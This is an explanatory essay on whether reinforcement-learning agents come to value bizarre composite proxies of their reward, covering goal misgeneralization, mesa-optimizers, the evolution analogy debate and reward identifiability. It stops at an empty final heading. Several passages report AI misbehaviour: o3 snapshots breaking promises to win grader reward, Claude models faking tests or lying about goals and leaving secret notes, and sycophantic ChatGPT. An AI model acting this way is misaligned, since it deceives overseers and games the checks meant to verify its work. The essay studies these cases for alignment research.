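# Can agents come to value bizarre compositional proxies of their training reward?

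## What it means to value a composite proxy

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score is the *training reward*. An agent's *learned objective* is whatever best explains its behaviour, including in situations unlike those of training. An agent can earn a high training reward even if its learned objective is a *proxy*, an objective that agrees with the reward in most or all training situations but differs from it elsewhere.

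A *composite proxy* depends on several features of the world taken together, rather than on a single feature such as a colour or a direction. The combination may look pointless to a human. Composite proxies matter to the long-running debate over whether advanced AI will have strange goals.

### How reward adjusts a network

The agent is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an observation and outputs a probability for each available action. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) describes the training cycle. The agent acts through a batch of episodes, each one a play of the game or an attempt at the task, and a reward function then scores its actions. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score, which makes high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.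 The cycle then repeats with the next batch.

The agent never receives the score in this cycle. Ringer prefers to compare reinforcement learning to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do, rather than to the usual example of a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits. Breeding eventually produces a dog that sits on command, even though no dog has ever been given a biscuit. The comparison is imperfect, since gradient descent edits one network and does not pick among a hundred, but it correctly shows that training works on behaviour, and that any inner workings that produce the behaviour will do.

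Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, put this point into a pair of equations. They consider a network that itself searches through possible plans for the one that best serves some internal objective. Write B for the training reward, M for the internal objective, θ for the parameters, π for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and E for an average over training situations. Then, in slightly simplified notation:

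θ(best) = the θ that maximises E[B(π(θ))]

π(θ) = the π that maximises E[M(π, θ)]

The internal objective M appears only in the lower line. Training compares policies by the reward they earn, so two networks with different internal objectives but the same behaviour in training get the same score. They may still behave differently *out-of-distribution* (in situations unlike those in training). Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent competently pursues the wrong objective in such situations.

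### The red cross

Take an agent that moves through simple rooms and earns one point for reaching a cross. The designer wants it to reach crosses. In every training room the cross happens to be red, and nothing else in the room is red or cross-shaped. At least four learned objectives would earn a perfect score. The agent might seek crosses, as the designer hopes. It might seek red things, which is a *simple correlate*, a proxy with one feature. It might give red and cross-shaped each a fixed value of its own, whatever the other feature is, and that makes an *additive composite*. Or it might seek only things that are both, an *interactive composite*, in which the value of one feature depends on another. With weights of 0.6 for red and 0.4 for the shape, the four objectives assign these values:

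| Object | Crosses | Red things | Separate weights | Only red crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue cross | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Red ball | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Blue ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every rewarded moment of training falls in the top row, where the columns agree. To tell the objectives apart, an experimenter needs a *distinguishing situation*, one in which two objectives call for different behaviour. A room with a blue cross and a red ball distinguishes the cross-seeker from the red-seeker, but not the red-seeker from the agent with separate weights, since both go to the ball when the objects are equally distant. Removing the ball would distinguish these two, because the agent with separate weights would then go to the blue cross and the red-seeker would have no reason to.

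The value of the red cross, minus the values of the red ball and the blue cross, plus the value of the blue ball, is zero for the additive composite and 1 for the interactive one. If the agent could collect several things, the additive agent would accept a red ball and a blue cross in exchange for one red cross, while the interactive agent would place no value on them.

What counts as a proxy depends on the reward. If the designer had rewarded only red crosses, the last column would be the intended objective and the other three would be proxies.

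An objective is *bizarre* if it seems arbitrary or pointless to a human observer, whether it is simple or complex. Always heading for the right-hand edge of the screen is a bizarre objective, but a very simple one. Health depends on many interacting factors, yet people don't find it odd to want it. Valuing a key only when there is a locked door is also sensible, even though the key's value depends on the door. Evidence that agents learn bizarre objectives is therefore not by itself evidence that they learn complex ones, or vice versa.

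Composites also differ in how they go wrong. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth describes three kinds of proxy. A "subset proxy" ignores some of the features that matter. A second kind uses all of them in a simpler formula, such as a plain sum where the true value is a weighted one. A third kind uses entirely different features that merely correlate with the ones that matter. Neth is writing about measures that people maximise, such as GDP in place of welfare, but the distinctions also apply to learned objectives.

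Neth's example of the subset proxy has two goods, happiness x and beauty y, and a budget that allows any combination with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If true value is x + y, the best point has about 3.32 of each. Maximising happiness alone gives 4.25 happiness and no beauty, which is a loss for anyone who started with 3 of each. If we change the example so that happiness counts double in true value, but the proxy is still x + y, maximising the proxy gives 3.32 of each, worth 9.97 against a best possible 10.21. Maximising happiness alone gives 8.50. Here the wrong formula loses much less value than the missing feature. In other cases the wrong formula can lose more, as with the agent that wants only red crosses, which attends to the right shape but ignores every blue cross.

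### Valuing a thing and reacting to it

Saying that an agent values red crosses should help us predict what it will do in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not optimizing for anything. We can always write down an objective that a system's behaviour maximises, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the system in fact does, but such an objective doesn't help us predict what the system will do next.

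Competence in new settings is better evidence. If the agent reaches red crosses in rooms with unfamiliar walls, where the movements it practised would fail, then the cross explains its path better than the movements do. A detour is better evidence still, because the agent gives something up to make one. A test could place a blue cross near the agent and a red ball at varying distances farther away, in a room where reaching either one ends the episode. If each step of distance reduces an object's value to the agent by 5 per cent, an agent with the weights in the table should choose the ball when it is up to seven steps farther away than the cross, and the cross when the difference is eight steps or more. An agent that values only red would go to the ball at any distance it could reach. An agent that makes detours for red crosses, but never for a red ball or a blue cross alone, is behaving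 as the interactive composite predicts.

Psychologists use a devaluation test to make a similar distinction in animals, between goal-directed actions, which depend on how much the animal currently values the outcome, and habits, which persist regardless. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of a nutritional drink. Before a test, the experimenters let them feed for 45 minutes, on one day with the flavour they had worked for and on another day with a different one. The experimenters then counted presses on a lever that delivered nothing. Mice with limited training pressed significantly less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, so their pressing was goal-directed.

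Both kinds of test can mislead. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if the procedure fails to devalue the outcome properly, researchers will mistake goal-directed action for habit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an artificial agent may miss a goal because it lacks the ability, and that a system with the wrong goals may behave well when that serves them. It proposes examining the network's internal representations alongside its behaviour.

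### What if there are only habits?

Many trained networks may have no objective in this sense. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" trained with policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, the presses strengthen whatever computations led to the act, perhaps something like "if there is trash in the middle of the view, run the grabbing routine". They do not strengthen thoughts about the button, because no such thoughts led to the act. Turner also argues that selection for reward does not show that agents will value reward, because training can select for other things just as strongly. If the goal is the only red object, for example, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Turner therefore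 expected that agents would not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake.

On this view, the question about composites is which triggers training has strengthened and what behavior they produce together in new situations. The additive composite is a pair of tendencies, one towards red and one towards crosses, that favored the same actions in training but may conflict later. The interactive composite is a single tendency triggered by the two features together. Additive composites form easily because their parts don't have to be linked, but they are also less alarming, since a set of approach reflexes may fail at the first unfamiliar obstacle.

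*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes an agent's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", which gain influence when the behaviour they cause earns reward. Some patterns are habits, or rote responses. Others, called motivations, favour actions that the agent believes will bring about some result. A "kludge" is a mixture of motivations that together earn the maximum reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, gives the example of a model that hard-codes the answers to test cases and also flatters the user. A motivation that operates only in certain contexts needs to match the reward only there, so a great many odd motivations are possible. Mallen and Shlegeris nevertheless see a pressure against very piecemeal mixtures. In each new training environment, such a mixture lacks a motivation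 suited to that environment, and training strengthens whatever broader motivation already favours the right action. They add that a kludge could survive if developers use only a handful of reward functions.

Reinforcement learning can produce an agent that plans ahead instead of acting only on habit. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Nobody had built planning into the agent, but the researchers found plans in its internal representations, and when they altered those plans, its actions changed accordingly. Evidence that an agent plans doesn't establish what goal its plans serve.

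The other finding bears on Turner's forecast about reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied snapshots of OpenAI's language model o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They further trained some copies of each snapshot on invented documents saying that the grader, the automated process that scores the model, rewards finishing the task, and other copies on documents saying that it rewards honesty. A late snapshot broke an explicit promise in order to finish its task 87 per cent of the time after the first kind of training and 9 per cent after the second. For an earlier snapshot the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. This is *reward-seeking*, choosing behaviour according to what the agent believes its grader will reward. It is a proxy like any other, because a reward-seeker and a faithful model act alike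 as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

It does not quite refute Turner, whose "reward optimizer" would rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without reward. The promise experiment never offers that choice. The measure also cannot show whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But Turner had largely left language models out of his analysis, and they have already been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. For these models, at least, an explanation based on habits formed without knowledge of the grader seems too simple.

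### The 2019 account of proxies

The question of what form a proxy can take goes back largely to Hubinger and colleagues. They called a network that runs its own search a *mesa-optimizer*, and called it *pseudo-aligned* if its internal objective matches the training reward on past data but not robustly on new data. In their first illustration, which resembles the red cross, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. When it later encounters blue doors and other red objects, it may go for the red objects.

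"Risks from Learned Optimization" divides pseudo-alignment by its cause. In *proxy alignment*, the agent pursues something causally linked to the reward. A cleaning robot might care about how often it sweeps a dusty floor, which cleans the floor as a side effect until the robot finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Or it might care about the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner and clean floors to collect it, until it discovers that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. More generally, the agent may promote something that increases both its internal objective and the reward. In *approximate alignment*, the network cannot represent the reward exactly and learns an approximation, such as an unweighted sum in place of a weighted one. In *suboptimality alignment*, the agent behaves as intended because of a mistake. A robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist will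 clean diligently as long as it believes that cleaning destroys dirt.

The paper also explains why more careful rewards may not help. Suppose pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else lights it, and the reward is for light. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that wants button presses behaves identically to one that wants light, and training selects on behaviour, so the delay doesn't lead training to favour the agent that wants light.

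Each of these robots cares about one quantity, but the definitions don't require that. Hubinger and colleagues mention an agent with "some set of proxy variables", but they don't say whether those variables would simply add together or combine in a more complicated way.

That leaves three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a trained network can have a composite proxy at all. One example would show that it can, even if researchers built it on purpose. The second is whether ordinary training favours composites over simpler objectives that earn the same reward. The answer depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, and finding it requires comparisons across many training runs. The third is whether anyone has observed a composite in an agent that nobody set out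 to give one. Seeing an agent go to a red cross isn't enough, because it might be pursuing only the colour or only the shape. Researchers also need to offer it a blue cross and a red ball separately.

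## The argument from evolution and its critics

Natural selection is the best-known example of a process that selects for one thing but produces minds that want other things. It favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness, yet people want food, company, sex, music and much else. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely heavily on this example in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect AI trained by current methods to acquire a complicated mix of strange drives, and to cause human extinction as a side effect once it is powerful enough. The claim about drives concerns the shape of learned objectives, while the extinction claim needs further premises about power.

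### Squirrels, taste buds and red barns

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, in the book's online supplement, sets out the comparison. Squirrels hide nuts, plausibly without any idea that winter is coming. Their ancestors varied in how strongly they felt the urge to hide nuts, and the urge spread because those with it survived more winters. In principle, a squirrel could want only to pass on its genes and store nuts as part of a plan to do so. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* imagines such a creature. It would need no separate drive to eat, because it would know that starving prevents reproduction, and it would not invent condoms or cookies. But such planning requires a brain with concepts of winter, food and mating, and squirrels had to survive the winter long before any of them could have had such a brain.

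Taste works the same way. To make people want nutrition itself, natural selection would have needed genes for a concept of health, genes for knowing which foods are healthy, and genes connecting that knowledge to appetite. Genes that tied the taste of sugar to pleasure were much more likely to arise by chance. Yudkowsky and Soares call human desires "proxies of proxies" because flavour was a proxy for nutrition, which was itself a proxy for fitness.

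*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…* gives the example of a robot trained to paint a barn red. The robot might come to like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks, or seeing bright colours. According to the piece, it would most likely end up with "a whole plethora of preferences", all of which lead to a red barn in training. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares more specifically expects AIs to end up valuing various correlates of the training signal "in weird and specific ways". He compares this to the complications of human tastes in food, such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted.

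As an argument about the shape of learned objectives, this comes to five premises:

1. Training selects on behaviour, not on aims. This allows for proxies of any shape.
2. The first drives form while the learner is too simple to represent the real target, so they attach to crude cues that happened to work. This supports *bizarre*.
3. Many pressures act at once and leave many drives behind. This supports *composite*.
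4. Which drives form depends on accidents of the learner's design and history. This supports *unpredictable*.
5. When the learner becomes more capable or gets new options, the balance among its drives shifts, and it pursues things that nobody saw it pursue in training. This supports *bizarre* and *unpredictable*.

Few people dispute that humans have drifted away from fitness, but Yudkowsky and Soares ran an online poll that amounts to a distinguishing situation. In it, a "shady superbeing" offers, for one dollar, to put one of your chromosomes into each of a million children born next year. Humans have 46 chromosomes, so the offer is worth about 21,739 children in genetic terms, far more than any ancestor could have hoped for. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9 per cent refused. At a price of $10,000, only 30 per cent accepted. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the results too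 seriously, since the respondents were Yudkowsky's followers and some may have distrusted the superbeing.

### What shape are human drives?

The supplement's animal examples are mostly simple correlates. Squirrels, for example, have an urge to hide nuts. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite studies in which the beavers ignored visible leaks that experimenters had made silent. This proxy is bizarre, but it has only one feature, the sound. It may also be a reflex that fails when the cue is missing, rather than an objective. These cases are good evidence for premise 2 but provide almost no evidence for premise 3.

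To assess premise 3, we have to look at the whole animal. A person wants sweetness, salt, friendship, beauty and more, and none of these alone explains their behaviour. But a long list of wants may still be an additive composite. The barn painter's "plethora of preferences" shows that many features count, but not whether the value of one depends on the others.

Soares's ice cream is a better example of an interactive composite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone rates frozen sweet cream at 9 out of 10, the same cream melted at 3, an ice cube at 1 and lukewarm water at 1. The test from the red cross gives 9 − 3 − 1 + 1 = 6, whereas an additive composite would give 0. Cold adds 6 points to the rating of sweet cream but none to that of water. The effect may be weaker than Soares suggests, since people also drink milkshakes, as a commenter points out under *And it was surprisingly good*,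 a blog post about an unusual dessert.

The same commenter gives another example of an interaction. Raw fish straight from the river disgusts most people, while sushi delights them, and the difference is whether they trust the fish to be safe. Hunger also changes the value of nearly every food. Human drives have many such dependencies, but many of them make sense for an animal that can starve or catch parasites. These examples show that a selection process can produce interactive preferences, but not that such preferences tend to be arbitrary.

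### Could anyone have predicted ice cream?

The dessert in the blog post comes from Yudkowsky. He argues that aliens who studied human ancestors closely could work out that humans would crave sugar, fat and salt, but would then predict a taste for bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes. The blogger made this dish with rendered bear fat and served it to fellow bloggers, six of whom filled in a survey. Three rated ice cream higher, two rated the bear fat higher and one gave both full marks. Both desserts averaged 8.5 out of 10.

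This was a small, self-selected group comparing a novelty with a memory of ice cream. Yudkowsky replied that the dish "sure is not a popular treat in supermarkets". Commenters answered that bears are much harder to farm than cows, and that cream, whose fat is already dispersed in water, is easier to digest in quantity than pure fat. Others suspected that these explanations relied on hindsight, and one asked whether the critics could make an equally good prediction about a product of evolution whose outcome they didn't already know.

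The disagreement is partly about how precise the prediction has to be. No one could predict ice cream from a liking for sugar alone. Someone who also considered fat, farming and digestion could reasonably guess at something sweet made from the milk of a domesticated animal, though it would still be hard to predict that it would be frozen. A coarse prediction is enough for someone who wants to know whether humans will overeat once food is cheap, but not for someone who wants to know which foods they will mass-produce. The blogger concedes to Yudkowsky that we can know people would enjoy a food without knowing which foods will fill the shops.

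Yudkowsky and Soares give a deeper example of premise 4 in *Human Values Are Contingent*. People wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. They offer one guess that ancestral primates predicted each other by using their own brains as a template, and that this machinery never fully separated from their own feelings. The shortcut worked because they all had the same kind of brain. An AI that learns about humans from text doesn't start with such a brain. Cultural accidents later shaped human values too, such as the role of Christian universalism in the decline of slavery.

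If this is roughly right, human kindness did depend on a series of accidents. But such accidents are less of an obstacle to prediction when the process can be repeated. Researchers can't rerun primate evolution to see how often kindness appears, but they can train a small network a hundred times from different random starting points and count how often a given proxy appears.

### Concepts that come before the reward

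Premise 2 is the most open to challenge. Natural selection could not have aimed human motivation directly at genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept. Carlsmith observes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that language models acquire their concepts in a different order. During pretraining, a model learns to predict a vast amount of human writing, and it needs some grasp of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty to do this well. Reinforcement learning comes later and can strengthen those concepts. Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand a concept without caring about it. He argues only that learning the concept so early makes it more likely to structure the model's motivations.

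In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that models already act against what they know. ChatGPT has fed the delusions of vulnerable users, even though language models readily explain in the abstract that this is harmful and unethical. They concede that the model may have trouble accessing that knowledge six hours into a conversation. They also argue that the training data are ambiguous, because the same ratings fit both "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful".

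The second reply supports the claim that agents come to value proxies, but it weakens the claim that those proxies are bizarre and compositional. An agent that does whatever earns a thumbs-up is pursuing a simple, familiar correlate. If pretraining supplies a concept that matches the reward almost perfectly, the learner has less need to assemble an odd one from crude cues, even when the supplied concept is the wrong one.

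Carlsmith does not think this removes the worry. He finds it quite plausible that the motivations of current systems would look strange if we understood them, and mentions the eerie written reasoning that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and OpenAI published from their work on scheming. But he warns against inferring strange goals from messy internal mechanisms. Human behaviour also comes from a messy mix of heuristics and circuits, so the high-level pattern of behaviour is what counts. For example, a network might use thousands of units to recognise a cross and still pursue only crosses.

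He also argues that strange motives need not be fatal. Image classifiers make mistakes on specially altered pictures that would never fool a person, yet they are reliable enough for real use. Similarly, an AI with odd motives might never try to seize power in the situations it actually meets. This argument addresses how dangerous strange motives would be, but not what form they would take.

### What natural selection trained

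Quintin Pope rejects the comparison itself in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), arguing that evolution set up a learning process and did not install values directly. Genes build a brain, including circuits that make some experiences rewarding, and the brain learns what to want during its lifetime. He calculates that at a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. When the brain dies, its learning is lost apart from what culture passes on, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network that will be used.

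Pope argues that ancestral and modern humans are the products of separate training runs, with much the same learning algorithm but different data, rather than a single system trained on the savannah and deployed in the supermarket. In his view, a modern child who eats ice cream and wants more has learned to like something that activated the child's reward circuits. A closer match for goal misgeneralization would be a child who concluded from eating ice cream that licking cold things is good, and then licked a frozen lamp post.

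Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism that separated human values from fitness, and AI training lacks that mechanism, then evolution is no evidence about AI at all. He compares the case to a carmaker whose cars explode because it fitted landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers have nothing to learn from it. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that neither Pope nor other sceptics propose this standard of evidence more generally. The objection has some force, because Pope's disanalogy does not undermine premise 1. Natural selection and gradient descent both act on what a creature or network does, not on its reasons.

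Pope's picture of the brain is also contested. In reply to a question posed in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution mostly designs a within-lifetime learning algorithm. He says another school, including the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, thinks such learning matters less, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to that school. The squirrel story fits better the more directly the genome specifies our drives.

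If Pope is right, much of the complexity of human appetite is in the reward, in circuits whose response to sugar, fat and salt varies with how full we are. AI developers often train on a complicated reward too, the output of a *reward model*, which is a network trained to predict human or other ratings. If the reward model has learned an odd mixture of features, an agent could come to value that mixture by learning its reward faithfully. The mixture would be a proxy for what the developers wanted, but not for the training reward.

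### The size of the genome

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise care with biological comparisons. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they point out that the human genome holds about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes, and has to produce an entire brain. Natural selection adds a few bits per generation, while gradient descent computes an adjustment for each of billions of parameters on every batch of text. They infer that natural selection favours simple solutions much more strongly. In their account, real friendship was a compact way for genes to build animals that looked like good friends, whereas gradient descent can store a huge number of separate patterns of friendly conversation with no friendship behind them.

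Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They argue that natural selection shapes behaviour only through genes, so its control is coarse and surprising drives are to be expected, whereas gradient descent acts on every parameter, so its results should follow the training data closely. They think upbringing is a better comparison. A person raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

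Neither inference quite works. Having room for a complicated set of drives makes such a set possible, but not necessarily likely. Fine control affects only behaviour that occurs in training, and in the example of the rooms with the red cross, nothing in training separated colour from shape. The upbringing example has the same weakness, because condemning interest is the behaviour the culture trained. To predict what a learner does in situations its training data don't cover, we need to know how strongly networks favour simple solutions, and we can't learn that from either comparison.

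### Is the claim testable?

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, mainly object that a theory of deep learning that makes predictions only about future superintelligence cannot fail any test today. Yudkowsky and Soares do list cases that they say fit "alien drives". These include an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that lied about its goals and left itself secret notes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet faking tests on coding tasks, an update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, that Hitler himself was human, and that the whole list fits a theory of "human drives" better.

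The critics are more persuasive on the narrower question of shape. Flattery and faked tests look like the pursuit of approval and passing marks, which are both simple correlates of reward. But the same page also has odder cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them, which is a bizarre way to pursue a sensible aim. GPT-5 has produced tortured, obscure prose that other language models judge to be delightful. That might be a real example of a taste no human has, and it could be a composite, since judging prose involves many features at once. Showing that it was a composite would require varying those features separately.

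Carlsmith similarly argues that people who treat each outburst by a chatbot as a sign that alignment is hard should also count the many unfamiliar situations in which chatbots behave well. He adds that most known cases of AIs going rogue involve goals a human can recognise, such as finishing the task, and that he has not yet seen an especially worrying case in which an AI pursued a really alien goal.

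In its general form, the claim rules out very little. Yudkowsky and Soares think ChatGPT is probably pursuing a mix of factors "too peculiar and complicated for any of us to guess at today", and almost any behaviour would fit that. But they also suggest narrower possibilities, for instance that it seeks a particular upbeat cadence in users' replies, or a particular kind of user satisfaction. An experiment could distinguish these two by comparing simulated users who are satisfied but write flatly with others who write cheerfully while getting poor help. So the criticism that the claim is unfalsifiable applies to its general form, but not to every version of it. A commenter on the Mechanize essay objects that some dangers will appear only in very capable systems, so waiting for evidence is a mistake. That is a reasonable defence of arguments about superintelligence, but a weaker one of a claim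 about what current training methods put into a network, since there are plenty of networks to examine.

### What the analogy can establish

Evolution is one clear case where selection for a single quantity produced minds with many drives, some of which interact. Anyone who argues that a simple training target must produce a simple objective has to explain why this case is not a counterexample. Pope's two-level account is a serious attempt to do so, because it traces much of the complexity to the reward circuits.

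The analogy cannot be used to estimate how often agents would come to value bizarre proxies. Billions of people share one ancestry, so as evidence they are closer to a single training run than to billions of them. Other species add further runs, but evolution shaped all of them through a genome of limited capacity, and their best-documented oddities are simple correlates of fitness, like the beaver's. The analogy also does not show whether an artificial agent's drives would add together or interact, since some human drives add together and others interact.

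The argument from evolution is more useful as a source of hypotheses. If premise 2 is right, an agent rewarded before it can represent the target should keep cruder proxies than an agent that can already represent the target when the rewards begin. There is no clean comparison of the two in nature, but an experimenter could train both on the same reward and then test them in the same situations, chosen to distinguish the target from its proxies.

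## How many objectives fit the same training rewards

The *hypothesis space* is the set of objectives that a trained agent could in principle have learned. In a small enough world we can count these objectives, which is useful to do before testing which one the agent has learned.

### Counting goals in a maze

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes that closely resemble the rooms with the red cross. Each maze has 8 by 8 cells and contains a goal object, such as a red cross. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 points for each step that doesn't reach it. There are 12 kinds of object, which combine three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

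Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent's goal is a set of objects to seek. Each of the 12 kinds is either in the set or not, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible goals. If the red cross is the only object in training, the goal has to include it, but training doesn't constrain the other 11 kinds. That leaves 2¹¹ = 2,048 goals that earn identical rewards in training. One is to seek everything red, and another is to seek red crosses, blue rings and black diamonds.

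Some of Brown and Young's mazes also contained a distractor, a second object that earned nothing. An agent that visits the distractor first usually wastes steps and loses points. If the distractor is a blue ring, perfect training would therefore rule out every goal that includes blue rings, half of those remaining. Each further kind of unrewarded object used as a distractor halves the number again, so a single goal remains only after all 11 kinds have been used.

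Few of the 2,048 goals have a short description. In some, the agent seeks every object whose colour is in a set that includes red and whose shape is in a set that includes the cross. There are 4 possible sets of colours and 8 of shapes, making 32 such goals, including "red things", "crosses" and "everything". The other 2,016 need an exception, an "or", or a plain list.

The gap widens quickly with more features. If each object is red or not, round or not, large or not, striped or not, and moving or not, there are 32 kinds of object and 2³² goals, or about 4.3 billion. Only 243 of these goals, or 3⁵, can be defined by requiring, forbidding or ignoring each of the five features. Of those, 10 depend on a single feature, 232 are conjunctions of two or more features, such as "red and round but not striped", and one is the goal of seeking everything.

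Now suppose that the reward is for objects with all five features, and that training also includes five unrewarded objects, each of which lacks exactly one of them:

| Kind of goal | Before training | After the rewarded object | After the five unrewarded objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any set of objects | 4,294,967,296 | 2,147,483,648 | 67,108,864 |
| Conjunctions, including single features | 243 | 32 | 1 |
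| Single features | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Six examples are enough to determine the goal of a learner that can acquire only conjunctions, but 67 million goals still fit six examples if the learner can acquire any goal.

Nearly all of the 4.3 billion goals (99.99 per cent) are interactive composites, which no additive composite can reproduce. An additive agent would seek any object whose total value passes some threshold. For five binary features, mathematicians have counted 94,572 sets of objects that such a rule can pick out. These include sets like "red and round", which an additive agent picks out if neither feature alone has enough value to pass the threshold but the two together do.

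### What the count leaves out

The number of possible goals depends on which features we choose to list. Adding a sixth binary feature would raise it from 2³² to 2⁶⁴ without changing anything about the agent or its training. This is one reason not to conclude from the count that a trained agent almost certainly has an interactive composite as its goal.

Many of the rival goals also never differ in the behavior they produce. If the agent in the maze later meets only red crosses, blue crosses and red rings, it can treat the two new objects in just four ways, so the 2,048 goals fall into four groups of 512. Goals in the same group differ only over objects that the agent will never see.

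Counting the goals that fit the training rewards doesn't show how likely a network is to learn each one. A learner that picked at random, with equal chances, from all the goals that fit its training could not generalize. After training on 11 of the 12 objects, it would still have a 50% chance of seeking the twelfth, however closely that object resembled the others. Real networks do generalize. Brown and Young generated a new maze for every episode, and their agents still learned to find the goal. So networks must have an inductive bias, perhaps towards simpler solutions. As Brown and Young observe, nothing in the training objective constrains what their agents do with new pairs of objects. Any pattern in those choices must therefore come from the inductive bias.

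The count does answer the question of possibility. Training rewards alone cannot rule out composite proxies unless the training situations are extremely varied.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Once goals can assign different amounts of value, there are infinitely many of them, so counting them no longer helps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) instead works out which changes to a reward function leave the best behaviour the same. The paper is part of research on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour.

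Doubling every reward is the simplest such change. A less obvious one is *potential shaping*. Give every state s of the environment an arbitrary number Φ(s), and let γ be the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it arrives one step later. Then replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action and s′ is the next state. Say that γ is 0.9, and that Φ is 10 in a doorway and 0 everywhere else. Entering the doorway now pays an extra 9. Leaving costs 10 one step later, which is worth 9 at the moment of entering, so the two cancel. Waiting in the doorway makes no difference, since each step there costs 1 and the discounted costs of staying forever also come to 9. On paper, this agent craves doorways and hates leaving them. In practice it behaves exactly like an agent with the original reward, in every environment. Richer data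 about behaviour cannot remove this ambiguity, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. For anyone worried about bizarre goals, though, it is harmless.

Other changes to the reward preserve the agent's behavior only under the training conditions. If an action can have several outcomes, we can move reward from one outcome to another as long as the average stays the same. Suppose a lever turns on a red light or a blue light with equal probability, and each light earns a reward of 1. An agent that values each light at 1 expects 1 from pulling the lever. An agent that values the red light at −504 and the blue light at 506 also expects 1, so it pulls the lever just as readily. If the chance of red rises to 60 per cent, the first agent still expects 1, but the second expects −100.

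Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any pattern of values over the actions whose effects differ between the old environment and the new one, some reward function fits the old environment perfectly and produces that pattern in the new one. The proof needs rewards that depend on the outcome of an action, and it places no limit on their size. In the example, a small change in the odds matters only because the rewards are enormous. An agent whose values stay within a modest range can surprise us much less.

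Amin and Singh (2016) are more optimistic in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider rewards that depend only on the state. Some ambiguity is just a choice of units, since multiplying rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them never changes behaviour. The rest arises because two different rewards can produce the same behaviour in one environment, and an experimenter can remove it by observing the agent in other environments. If the experimenter can choose what every action does, and the agent always acts optimally, a small, logarithmic number of environments is enough.

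Varied training narrows the possible objectives only if it separates features that otherwise occur together. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) links the ambiguity to the differences in features that an agent's possible paths can produce. In the rooms with the red cross, every path collects both redness and the cross shape, or neither. Training therefore requires the additive agent's two weights to sum to 1 but doesn't determine either weight. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 fit, but so do 3 for red and −2 for the shape, which would make the agent avoid blue crosses. Adding one room with a rewarded blue cross would determine both weights, which no number of extra rooms with red crosses could do.

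### When the agent makes mistakes

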